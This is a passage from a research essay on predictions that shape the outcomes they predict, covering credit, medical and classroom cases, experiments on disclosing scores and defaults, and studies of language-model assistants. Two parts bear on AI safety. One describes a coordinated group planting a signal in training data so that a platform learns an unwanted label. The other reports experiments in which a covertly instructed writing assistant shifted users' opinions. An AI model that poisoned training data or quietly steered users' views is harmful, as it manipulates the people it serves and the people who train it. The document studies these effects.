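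The argument shows that a correct announcement exists but not how to find it. The assumption about jumps is also controversial. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think it misrepresents how people behave and that the result therefore hardly ever applies.

Schools are a plausible example of a jump, because counsellors often give extra help to students whose predicted risk of dropping out is above a fixed threshold. Suppose a school helps every student with a predicted risk above 30 per cent, and the help reduces the true risk from 40 to 20 per cent. If the model predicts more than 30 per cent, 20 per cent of students drop out, and if it predicts 30 or less, 40 per cent do. No prediction is correct, and a builder who keeps retraining the model will alternate between 20 and 40 per cent forever.

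In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (ICML 2025), Perdomo proves that accurate predictions are possible even when they influence the outcomes. He starts with a procedure that predicts one case at a time, corrects for its past errors, and works even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. The final predictor picks at random among the rules the procedure used. Its average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, and it can be accurate within many groups of people as well as overall.

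In Perdomo's model, the person building the predictor doesn't need to know how people react, or even that they do. Perdomo notes that someone who looked only at the resulting records might think the predictor was very good and had no influence.

When a tiny change in a prediction can sharply change how people react, predictions may be accurate only on average. In the school example, the predictor could announce 30 per cent for a randomly chosen half of the students and 30.01 per cent for the rest. If 40 per cent of the first half and 20 per cent of the second then dropped out, the overall rate would be 30 per cent, but each prediction would be wrong by about ten points for its own half. The algorithms Perdomo works through ensure that predictions pass checks that change gradually with the announced figure, and such checks can't distinguish 30 from 30.01.

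Perdomo also shows that predictions can be right on average and still have the worst possible squared error. In his example, an event is one percentage point more likely than announced if the announcement is 50 per cent or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. A predictor that hovers around 50 per cent is right on average, but it makes the event close to a coin toss, so the squared error is about 0.25. Announcing 0 or 100 per cent would reduce the error to 0.01. He concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

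That follows if accuracy is the only goal. But if the event is a loan default, one borrower in a hundred defaults when the announced risk is 0 per cent and ninety-nine default when it is 100 per cent, yet both predictions get the same excellent score for accuracy. Perdomo recognises that people may have to rethink what they want from predictions, and his example is a strong argument for doing so before anyone uses predictions to steer outcomes.

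### Accurate medical models that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, *Patterns*, 2025) shows that a model can stay accurate after a hospital introduces it and still be harmful. Hospitals often keep checking a model after they introduce it and take continued accuracy as a sign that it is safe, so they can mistake a harmful model for a safe one.

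In their main example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who would benefit and continues treating those who don't.

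They give no survival figures for this case, so the ones here are invented. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 per cent without it. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 70 per cent survive either way. The two groups are the same size. The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that the model scores a random survivor above a random patient who died, counting ties as half. It was about 0.65 when the centre treated everybody and is about 0.75 after the change. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the patients it marked as worse off now die sooner.

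Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under simple conditions, one can tell from a change in a model's AUC whether the patients whose treatment changed are better or worse off, provided one also knows what doctors did before. The proof assumes that the model divides patients into two groups whose sizes stay the same. It also assumes that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody and now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so that only one group's treatment changes.

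| Treatment before the model | Treatment with the model | If discrimination improves | If it worsens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

A hospital that knows only the model's accuracy can't tell which row applies. It may keep a harmful model because its discrimination improved, or withdraw a helpful one because its discrimination fell. In simulations, such harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

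Calibration, which is whether events happen as often as the model predicts, gives a better warning at first. The model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 per cent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after it starts to guide treatment only if the treatment didn't change or the change didn't affect the outcome. A model that is well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment was therefore useless for the decision. Once somebody retrains the model, it will correctly predict 20 per cent survival and the warning will disappear.

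Their definition of harm covers only the outcome the model predicts. The cancer centre had a reason for giving less radiotherapy, and a patient might accept a lower chance of surviving six months to avoid the side effects. The conditions are also narrow, since doctors rarely treat everybody or nobody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already introduced without proper tests. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives the predictions to some caregivers, chosen at random, and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They observe that American and European medicines regulators, in their guidance on AI, still plan mostly to monitor predictive performance.

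### Rules that people cannot see

In the models so far, people's reactions are part of a formula. In research on "strategic classification", people choose their reactions by comparing the benefit of a better decision with the effort or money needed to change the facts about themselves that the system uses. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this as the main difference from performative prediction, which assumes only that reactions are reasonably smooth.

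The standard model of strategic classification assumes that everyone knows the rule. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when a lender keeps the rule secret and applicants have to guess it. It defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that secrecy causes when the lender uses a rule designed to withstand gaming. It also gives a condition under which secrecy is certain to increase error, so that the lender would do better to publish the rule.

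Secrecy can cause a lender to make more mistakes. Suppose applicants with savings of at least $1,000 are good risks, and anyone can borrow up to $500 from relatives to look richer. The lender allows for this by requiring $1,500. If the requirement is public, a good risk with $1,200 borrows $300 and gets her loan, while someone with $900 can reach only $1,400, so the lender makes no mistakes. If the requirement is secret, the woman with $1,200 doesn't know to borrow the $300, and the lender turns her down. If one applicant in ten is in her position and none of them guesses the rule, the price of opacity, meaning the increase in the lender's error rate due to secrecy, is ten percentage points.

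Unequal knowledge changes who loses out. Suppose half of these applicants have a friend at the bank who tells them about the $1,500. They get their loans and the others don't, although both groups have the same savings. The lender may then conclude from its records that people with such friends are better customers.

Publishing the rule also burdens applicants. The woman with $1,200 was a good risk all along, but she has to borrow from her relatives to prove it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, across a broad range of assumptions about how people behave, those of the standard model lead to the optimal rules that burden applicants most. They also report that the standard model's stable points disappear if even a small share of people don't respond strategically. Conclusions drawn from a fully informed population may therefore fail if even a few people are uninformed, as is normal in lending.

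### Measuring power and using it together

A builder can steer people only if they respond to changes in the prediction. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner's measure of performative power quantifies this. A firm's performative power is the largest average shift in people's outcomes that it could cause by changing its algorithm. At the stable point of 40 per cent in the credit example, announcing 0 per cent would lower the default rate by 20 percentage points, and announcing 100 per cent would raise it by 30. A company that could announce any rate would therefore have a performative power of 30 points.

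According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the accuracy a firm can gain by steering, beyond what it gets from fitting the present data, is at most proportional to its power, so a firm without power gains nothing from knowing about feedback. In one model they review, two firms offering interchangeable services reduce each other's power to zero. That model assumes that people know the rules they face and will move to whichever firm suits them better. Customers who don't realise that a service is steering them have less reason to leave it, so hidden influence could preserve power that competition would otherwise remove.

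An investigator can estimate a platform's power without understanding its algorithm, because the effect of any single change the platform could make is a minimum estimate of that power. In an online experiment with a browser extension, researchers found that consistently moving the top search result down could divert as much as 66 per cent of its clicks. They imagined a website that gets 80 per cent of its search visitors from Google, with 70 per cent of those arriving while the site is among the top two results. They reduced the effect by a fifth because it is weaker for the second position, multiplied the figures (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66), and concluded that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic. The 80 and 70 per cent figures are assumptions, but an outsider could look up the real ones.

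People can also use a system's dependence on their data to steer it back. Hardt and colleagues proposed a model of this in 2023. A group agrees on a signal, such as an invisible watermark in its members' videos, and attaches it to examples that carry the label they want the system to learn. If the firm trains on everyone's data, it may learn to give that label to anything with the signal. When α is the group's share of the population and ξ is how often the signal occurs by chance in ordinary data, the probability of success is at least

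1 − ξ(1 − α)/α

If the signal turns up by chance in one case in a thousand, a group of 1 per cent of the population succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If it turns up in one case in ten thousand, 0.1 per cent is enough. These group sizes are theoretical and assume that the firm learns the best possible rule from the data it receives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say a weaker version of the result still holds if the firm learns a less than optimal rule or if group members can't change the labels.

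They also calculate what members would earn. If the platform's promotion is worth $100 to a seller and the signal is at most half as common in ordinary data as the group is in the population, each member gains at least $50 on average. The gain grows with the value of the promotion, so the more a platform's predictions affect people's incomes, the more a group can gain by influencing them.

The members need to know only that the platform learns from their data and which signal they have agreed to use. They don't need to see the algorithm. They do have to act together, since a single seller with a watermark will almost certainly achieve nothing. The model leaves out the possibility that a firm notices the signal and deletes the examples. Borrowers would find the strategy harder than sellers do, because most of what a lender knows about them comes from banks and employers, and they have few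 places to put a watermark.

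## Experiments on telling people about scores and defaults

Borrowers who learn their scores may try harder to save or may give up, and a formula can't settle which. Researchers have run experiments in which they give some people information, withhold it from others, and compare what the groups do. The most famous experiment on the effect of predictions depended on misleading the people who received them.

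### The Oak School experiment

Robert Rosenthal, a Harvard psychologist, found that students who believed their laboratory rats were bright handled them more often and more gently than students who believed theirs were dull. In a 1963 article, he suggested that children might also become brighter if their teachers expected them to. *Being Honest About the Pygmalion Effect* (2015) recounts that the article prompted Lenore Jacobson, the principal of Spruce School in South San Francisco, to write to him and offer her help. Rosenthal and Jacobson later gave her school the pseudonym "Oak School".

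*Pygmalion in the classroom* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes an experiment in which pupils took an intelligence test near the start of the school year. Their teachers probably didn't recognise the test. The researchers told them that it was the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition" and that it had identified children who were about to make rapid progress. No such test existed, and the researchers had chosen these "spurters" at random. According to Claiborn (1969), they chose about 20 per cent of the children in each class, with three classes per grade from first to sixth. Neither the pupils nor, apparently, their parents heard about the predictions, so any effect on a child had to come through the teacher.

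Because the choice was random, the spurters should on average have been no different from their classmates. Rosenthal and Jacobson reported that the spurters still gained more on the test, and Time's *Teachers Blooming by Deception* reported a "dramatic improvement" after eight months.

Other psychologists had objected as early as 1966, according to the foreword to Elashoff and Snow's *Pygmalion Reconsidered* (1971). They thought it implausible that a few words to a teacher would raise IQ when much more intensive efforts had achieved little, and they saw weaknesses in the study's design, measurement and analysis. Snow later pointed out that the publisher had standardised the test only for scores between 60 and 160. Some of the spurters' recorded scores were far outside that range. One child supposedly rose from 17 to 110, and another from 133 to 202. Leaving out all scores outside the range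 made the effect disappear.

Many attempted replications followed, along with a controversy that *Beleaguered Pygmalion* (Spitz, 1999) calls acrimonious. Later reviewers generally think that teachers' expectations affect pupils, but usually not by much. The effect also seems to depend on timing. When teachers had already known their pupils for more than two weeks, telling them about a child's supposed promise made almost no difference. Those teachers were no more aware than the others that a prediction could influence them, but they had other evidence about the child.

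The experiment also shows why awareness of such effects is hard to study. If Rosenthal and Jacobson had told the teachers that the names were random, the teachers would have had no expectations to pass on. The Oak School experiment could not test whether awareness helps, because it had no second group of teachers who believed the predictions but also knew that believing them might affect the children.

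### Telling borrowers what a model predicts

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Kevin Bauer and Andrej Gill studied a prediction's influence without inventing the prediction. They recruited 566 people online to play the borrower in an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units of money, each worth ten US cents, and either keeps them or sends them all to the borrower. If she sends them, they triple to 30, and the borrower decides how many to return. He can keep them all. The investor comes out ahead only if he returns more than 10.

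Before the game, the borrowers answered questions about 15 personal traits. Bauer and Gill did not tell them why, so that nobody could tailor their answers. A machine-learning model then used 12 of the traits to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units. In tests on earlier data, the model was right about 63 per cent of the time.

The game had five versions. In one, borrowers heard nothing about a prediction. In the other four, they learned that either a machine-learning model or human experts had made one, and whether the investor had seen it before she invested. The "expert" predictions came from a simple rule that Bauer and Gill had derived from the judgements of 35 researchers.

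Borrowers who heard about predictions had to say how much they would return if their prediction was high and how much if it was low, before they learned which one was theirs. This let Bauer and Gill observe how people would react to predictions the model never made about them, which is nearly impossible with real credit scores. The borrowers had a reason to take both decisions seriously, because either could determine how much they earned.

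The average repayments, in units, were:

| What the borrower learned | High prediction (more than 10) | Low prediction (10 or less) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction, which the investor saw | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Model's prediction, which the investor did not see | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts' prediction, which the investor saw | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts' prediction, which the investor did not see | 13.58 | 10.74 |

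Borrowers who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units. Those who learned that the model had given them a low prediction, and that the investor had seen it and invested anyway, returned a quarter less. A high prediction raised repayments by about 11 per cent. In the formal models, this corresponds to a feedback strength above zero, even though no lender had changed anyone's terms.

Most of this came from borrowers the model had misjudged. Bauer and Gill used an earlier survey question to sort borrowers into those who tend to return favours and those who don't. Those who tend to return favours repaid 13.73 units if they heard no prediction, but only 9.49 if they learned that the investor had seen a low prediction from the model. Among the others, a high prediction raised repayments from 9.41 to 12.46. Predictions that matched a borrower's type made no significant difference. But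 "misjudged" is a loose description, because the survey question was a weak guide to behaviour. Among borrowers who heard no prediction, it correctly indicated whether they would return more than 10 units only 63.4 per cent of the time.

Disclosing the predictions also made the model look better. Its AUC, the measure of discrimination from the last section, was 0.567 among borrowers who heard no prediction, not much above the 0.5 expected from chance. It was 0.603 among those who were told the model's prediction and that the investor had seen it. A lender that disclosed its scores for the sake of fairness could therefore make its own errors harder to detect, because some of the people it had wrongly scored would start to behave as predicted.

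### Anchors and excuses

Bauer and Gill offer two explanations. One is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their judgements close to a figure or cue they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. The other is that a low prediction may have suggested to borrowers that a low repayment was normal.

To check this, Bauer and Gill asked borrowers how much they thought an investor who had sent them money expected to get back. Those who heard no prediction guessed 12.56 units on average. Those who learned of a low prediction by the model that the investor had not seen guessed 9.14, even though a prediction she hadn't seen was no evidence of what she expected. Repayments also fell, from 12.15 to 10.45, but across all borrowers the drop was not quite significant by the usual standard. It was significant among the generous borrowers whom the model had misjudged.

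The other explanation is what economists call moral wiggle room, an ambiguity that people use as an excuse for acting selfishly. If an investor saw a low prediction and sent the money anyway, the borrower can tell himself that she doesn't care much about getting it back. Borrowers in this position guessed that she expected only 5.79 units. That belief is convenient for the borrower, but an investor who expected so little would have been better off keeping her 10 units, so she more likely meant to show trust.

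When experts made the low prediction, borrowers had nearly the same excuse for returning less, but they didn't use it. They guessed that the investor expected 6.37 units and returned 12.03, about as much as borrowers who heard no prediction. Bauer and Gill attribute this to borrowers' assumption that investors trusted the experts more than the model. On average, borrowers thought investors would expect the experts to be right 73.1 per cent of the time and the model 63.6 per cent. An investor who ignored the experts therefore seemed to be taking a bigger risk for the borrower's sake, and the borrower felt obliged to repay that kindness.

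The borrowers were wrong about this. Investors expected the experts and the model to be about equally accurate, at 66 and 66.9 per cent. Borrowers seem to have paid some investors less because they misjudged how much those investors trusted the model. This mistake falls under the last row of the table in the first section, which covers what a person knows about what others know.

Bauer and Gill admit that other explanations are possible. Borrowers may have been more eager to prove human critics wrong than to prove a machine wrong, or they may have been punishing both the investor and the model for misjudging them. Two groups also repaid quite different amounts despite having almost the same guesses about the investor's expectations, so those guesses can only partly explain how much borrowers repaid.

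### Disclosing a score without its influence

Bauer and Gill told borrowers what the prediction was, where it came from, and whether the investor had seen it. In the main version they also described the type of model and how it worked in general. They didn't explain why the model made a particular person's prediction, let anyone contest a prediction, or warn borrowers that hearing one might change how much they repaid. On the scale in the first section, this disclosure took borrowers to the third row but not the fourth.

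The experiment gives good evidence that disclosing a score can itself influence people, which is often relevant to arguments about transparency. If a lender tells a real borrower her score, it may affect her directly, by changing what she thinks people like her do, as well as through her interest rate. The experiment gives no evidence that awareness of influence is useless or harmful, because Bauer and Gill never tried to produce that awareness.

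Bauer and Gill suggest telling people that a score is only a probability, explaining why a decision-maker ignored it, and letting people correct their data before anyone calculates a score. These proposals are sensible and don't involve secrecy, but the experiment didn't test them. It also didn't test a warning such as "people who see this prediction tend to move towards it". The evidence on such warnings comes from research on defaults.

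### Warning people about defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, such as a box already ticked on a form. Bovens suspected that nudges work best when people are unaware of them, and this led researchers to test what happens when they tell people about a default.

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked university alumni and newspaper readers to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document saying which treatments a person would want if she became too ill to speak for herself. Some received a form with the life-prolonging options already ticked, and others a form that favoured comfort. Some learned about the defaults before they filled in the form and some only afterwards. Everyone then chose again on a form with nothing ticked. The percentages who chose comfort, averaged over five treatments such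 as dialysis and feeding tubes, were:

| When people made the choice | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any warning | 46.9 | 30.2 | 16.7 |
| After a warning | 50.7 | 41.2 | 9.5 |
| Again on a blank form, after a late warning | 47.3 | 36.3 | 11.0 |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still worked, on average, after a warning. But among people warned in advance, the effect was more than two-fifths smaller than without a warning, and it was statistically significant for only one of the five treatments, dialysis. They say only that the warning may have weakened the default without eliminating it, though later writers often cite the study as showing that disclosure makes no difference.

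The default had no effect on a more general question about the goal of care. More than three-quarters of the answers favoured comfort, whichever option was ticked in advance and whenever people learned about the default. Most people presumably already had a firm view on this and less firm views about dialysis. As with the teachers who knew their pupils, having their own view seems to have protected people better than a warning did.

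The warning told participants what a default was and that others had received the opposite one, but not that defaults sway people's choices. A participant could have read it as instructions for filling in a form. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, went further and told people how a default was meant to affect them.

In one of their experiments, 429 online workers could complete up to ten extra surveys for two cents each. They completed 9.56 on average if the extra surveys were included by default and 7.03 if they had to add them, and telling them about the default's intended effect made no significant difference. In another, people at a university were offered free hot chocolate. All of them took whipped cream when a sign said it was included unless they asked otherwise, as did 90 per cent when a second sign explained the purpose of the default. When the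 default was no cream, only 6 per cent asked for cream if there was no explanation and 2 per cent if there was one.

Steffel and colleagues combined the results of four experiments, leaving out the hot chocolate results because so few people had departed from the default. The default had a large effect whether or not the researchers disclosed it, and disclosure made no significant difference. They argue that people fail to resist because they don't know how. A default, they think, makes people think first of reasons to keep it, and knowing that someone wants them to keep it doesn't give them reasons to choose the alternative. In later experiments, asking people to explain why they preferred one option or the other reduced the default's effect.

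This fits the argument that people need tools for comparing options more than general warnings. It also suggests that a warning might have done little to reduce anchoring among Bauer and Gill's borrowers. Steffel and colleagues cite earlier research in which anchors affected people's judgements even when they knew the anchors were irrelevant or manipulative. Moral wiggle room is different because it depends on the borrower not knowing why the investor ignored the prediction. If the investor had said "I trust you to send back at least 15", the borrower would have had much less of an excuse.

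In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used a default to increase people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions in a laboratory experiment. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect, and the researchers found no sign that people's dislike of being pushed around played a role. In an earlier version of the paper, they had called the results for the message about influence "somewhat inconclusive".

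### Whether people take in the warning

The wider literature mostly agrees with these results. In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviewed the experiments and concluded that disclosure generally doesn't make nudges less effective. But in one study he describes, a disclosure reduced the share of people who donated part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 per cent. In several others, at least one disclosure made people more likely to go along with the default. *Transparency effects on policy compliance* suggests this may be because people find someone more persuasive if he volunteers what he is trying to do.

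The experiments leave open whether awareness ever helps, because many participants didn't become aware of anything. Michaelsen reports that in several studies only about half of the participants, or fewer, could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure. In one pair of experiments, about a third noticed an option that the researchers had selected for them in advance, and only almost 60 per cent did when a message pointed it out. In another study, 71 per cent of students noticed a default that nobody had told them about. A warning that some people miss and others don't need will have a small average effect, even if it helps those who learn something from it.

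The warnings also differ between studies. Michaelsen notes that Bruns and Paunov (2021), in *Why Policymakers Should Be Transparent About the Behavioural Interventions They Use*, counted nine aspects of a nudge that researchers had disclosed. Some messages say only that a default exists, some say what it is for, and some are worded so warmly that they may add pressure. In one study, the message influenced people slightly more than the default did. Comparing people who read such a message with people who read nothing can't isolate the effect of awareness.

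### Judging an influence and resisting it

Disclosure can change what people think of an influence even if it doesn't change their choices. Steffel and colleagues had 779 people imagine renting a flat with optional amenities. Those who learned beforehand how the landlord's default was meant to affect them rated it slightly fairer (5.58 against 5.25 out of 7). In a follow-up with 817 people, the landlord explained the default's influence either before or after they chose. People who heard beforehand thought his conduct was more ethical (4.98 against 4.42) and were more willing to deal with him again (4.71 against 3.95).

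According to Michaelsen, other experiments have often found that disclosure leaves people's sense of autonomy and satisfaction unchanged, although some studies agree that people think worse of an influencer when they learn about the influence only afterward. This matters for a lender that discovers the effect of its rates and is deciding when to tell its borrowers.

These ratings bear on whether hidden influence wrongs people, but they can't settle it, because a practice can seem fair and still treat people badly. They have little to do with whether people can resist the influence. In Steffel and colleagues' experiments, tenants who were told about the default in advance approved of the landlord more but were about as likely to accept the option he had preselected. A lender could truthfully report that its customers appreciated a warning about its rates, even if as many of them failed to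 repay their loans as before.

### From the laboratory to loans, jobs and courts

The investment game isolates the borrower's reaction to her score. Every borrower had 30 units to repay from, whatever the prediction, so a low score never made repayment harder. A real borrower who pays $300 a month may default because she has run out of money, regardless of how she interprets her score. The game therefore doesn't measure how much harm the interest rate does.

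The experiment also involved very little money. Borrowers earned an average of $3.26 for about ten minutes' work, and those who kept everything faced no bad credit record or angry letters. Bauer and Gill expect smaller effects where the law or reputation limits what people can do. For example, a borrower who learns of a low score might pay late but not default. Each borrower played the game only once, so Bauer and Gill can't say whether an anchor would last through a five-year loan.

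The results may apply to fewer people in hiring than in lending. In the game, a low prediction could affect repayment only if the investor sent the money anyway, and investors who saw a low prediction did so 15.4 per cent of the time. An applicant whom a firm rejects because of her score never does the job, so learning of the score can't affect her work there. The few it hires despite a low score might put in less effort if they found out, though a manager who saw them every day could correct this. Lenders often charge people with low scores more instead of refusing them, so many more people could learn of a low score and still have a loan to repay. But a lender that charges more has followed the score, so its borrowers would lack the excuse that somebody ignored it, and anchoring would be the greater worry.

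The game is a very indirect guide for courts. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score is in some ways like an investor who ignores a low prediction. But the defendant may go to prison if he reoffends, and we can't infer much about his decision whether to reoffend from how people divide three dollars. Nobody could ethically run the Oak School experiment on defendants by giving some of them false scores. But without changing the scores or the judges' decisions, a court could tell a randomly chosen half of the defendants it releases what their scores were, and later compare how many in each half reoffend. It could also give some of those it told a warning about the score's influence and a way to dispute the score.

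## Experiments on AI-written text and advice

A writing assistant predicts how a sentence will continue and shows the writer the rest. If she accepts the suggestion, the prediction comes true because she saw it. The assistant's target is what people write, but it may also change what they believe. Like the reader of a news feed, the writer gets no outside sign that her opinions have shifted, so much depends on whether she notices the influence or someone tells her about it.

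### Assistants that favour one side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, in reply to a post on a mock Reddit discussion page. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The others had an assistant based on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society when helping 508 of them and bad when helping the other 491.

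Independent judges then rated each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Participants' opinions shifted less than their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small effects.

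Haste explains part of the effect on the writing, since people who finished in under 160 seconds were affected most. But those who took four to six minutes also leaned towards the assistant's side, and participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Participants' writing leaned that way from the first sentence, whereas Jakesch and colleagues think arguments alone would have changed people's minds more gradually. They suggest that people without firm views may partly infer what they think from what they write.

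To find out whether people noticed, the researchers asked how far they agreed that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10 per cent of people who shared the assistant's opinion noticed the imbalance, compared with 30 per cent of those who didn't. The researchers also asked how far people agreed that the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, and about 34 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second agreed.

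These answers are weaker evidence of unawareness than they seem. Participants who found the suggestions one-sided but sensible had no good way to answer the first question. On the second, many who said that the assistant hadn't changed their thinking may have been right, since the share of people who called social media good rose by only ten percentage points, and about a quarter of those with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions. The researchers couldn't show that these participants were wrong, because a comparison between groups doesn't identify the individuals whose views the assistant had changed.

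At the end, participants also reported what they had thought about social media before the discussion. Because the researchers had assigned the assistants at random, the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same, but their recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people apparently misremembered their earlier view as closer to the assistant's, which would make it hard for them to notice that they had changed their minds.

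Jakesch and colleagues did not test a warning, but several of them later did in two experiments with 2,582 people. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) first described these experiments in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty or let felons vote. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, a news report on the published study, says the AI assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and felons' voting rights. In a later survey, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, whichever way it leaned. Most participants were unaware of its bias.

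The researchers told some people about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. This is the most direct evidence so far that people can be told about a bias and still absorb it. But according to Mor Naaman of Cornell University, a member of both research teams, the researchers warned people only that the assistant was biased and that they should be careful. A person who hears this still has to work out how far the assistant has shifted her views, and if she hears it after writing the essay, she can no longer write it differently.

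The assistant also influenced people more than static text with similar suggestions did. If people had only weighed the arguments, both should have influenced them about equally. Writing with the assistant therefore seems to have an effect of its own, although people may also have read the static text less attentively.

Naaman told Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change an election result. He is right that small effects can matter if millions of people use the same model. But voters usually know more about the candidates than these participants knew about fracking, and the study measured survey answers rather than votes.

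### Learning a system's bias

People can also pick up a bias from a system that makes no arguments. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, report several experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In one, 50 people saw each set of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time.

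The researchers trained a neural network on these answers, and it classified 65 per cent of new sets as sad. It exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. A model can reduce its errors by giving the more common answer more often when it can learn little from the faces. When the researchers trained the network on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "sad", it classified every set as sad.

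Another 50 people then judged the sets of faces, saw the network's answer for each, and could change their own. They called 49.9 per cent of the sets sad before they had seen any of the network's answers, and 61 per cent by the last round. These were their first answers, given before they saw the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on these people's answers, so they observed only one turn of the loop. A company that kept retraining its system on its users' judgements might repeat the loop many times.

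A further group saw the same network's answers but believed that another participant had given them. These people ended at 55 per cent. They changed their answers in 17 per cent of disagreements, compared with 33 per cent for people who knew the answers came from an AI. Telling people the truth about the source therefore increased the influence of an inaccurate network, probably because they expected a machine to be better at the task.

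Glickman and Sharot measured awareness in a different task. They asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Each person worked with three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about two points, and the correct one reduced their average error from 15 points to 13.5. Afterwards, participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the correct algorithm about a point higher than the biased one, although the two had influenced them equally on the researchers' measures.

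This is better evidence of unawareness than the writing study provides, because it compares what people reported with what happened to their answers. But there is no correct rating from 1 to 7, and the researchers had to put a gain in bias and a gain in accuracy on a common scale to call them equal. Participants may also have taken the question to mean how much they had chosen to rely on each algorithm. Nobody told them which algorithm was biased, and they might easily have allowed for the bias if told that algorithm B ran 25 points too high. Glickman and Sharot recommend testing whether greater awareness would help, but they didn't test it.

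Their last main experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers requested photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Fifty people, who had been told that an AI made the images, viewed them three at a time for a second and a half. They then chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked the White man 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent before they saw the images. The choices of a control group that looked at abstract patterns hardly changed. Knowing that the images were artificial did not prevent the shift, but it may have reduced it, since no group saw the images without being told.

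### Labelling a persuasive message

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the label alone. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each read a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others, falsely, that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

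The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. This interval rules out a large loss of persuasion, because even at its low end the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Overall, messages with the AI label were not significantly less persuasive than those with the human label, though older participants were about three points less persuaded by the same message when it had the AI label.

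Participants can't have missed the label in the way that many people missed the warnings about defaults, because when the researchers asked who had written the message, 94.6 per cent of those shown the AI label believed it. Among people who saw no label, 39 per cent thought a human had written the message, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

The study's design gave readers little reason for distrust, however. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in the messages, chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and called the AI an expert. Other researchers have found that a label can matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that advice came from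 an AI thought its author less competent, but were just as willing to follow the advice or pass it on. Readers can think less of an author and still accept the author's view, much as the tenants in the last section thought better of an honest landlord without choosing differently.

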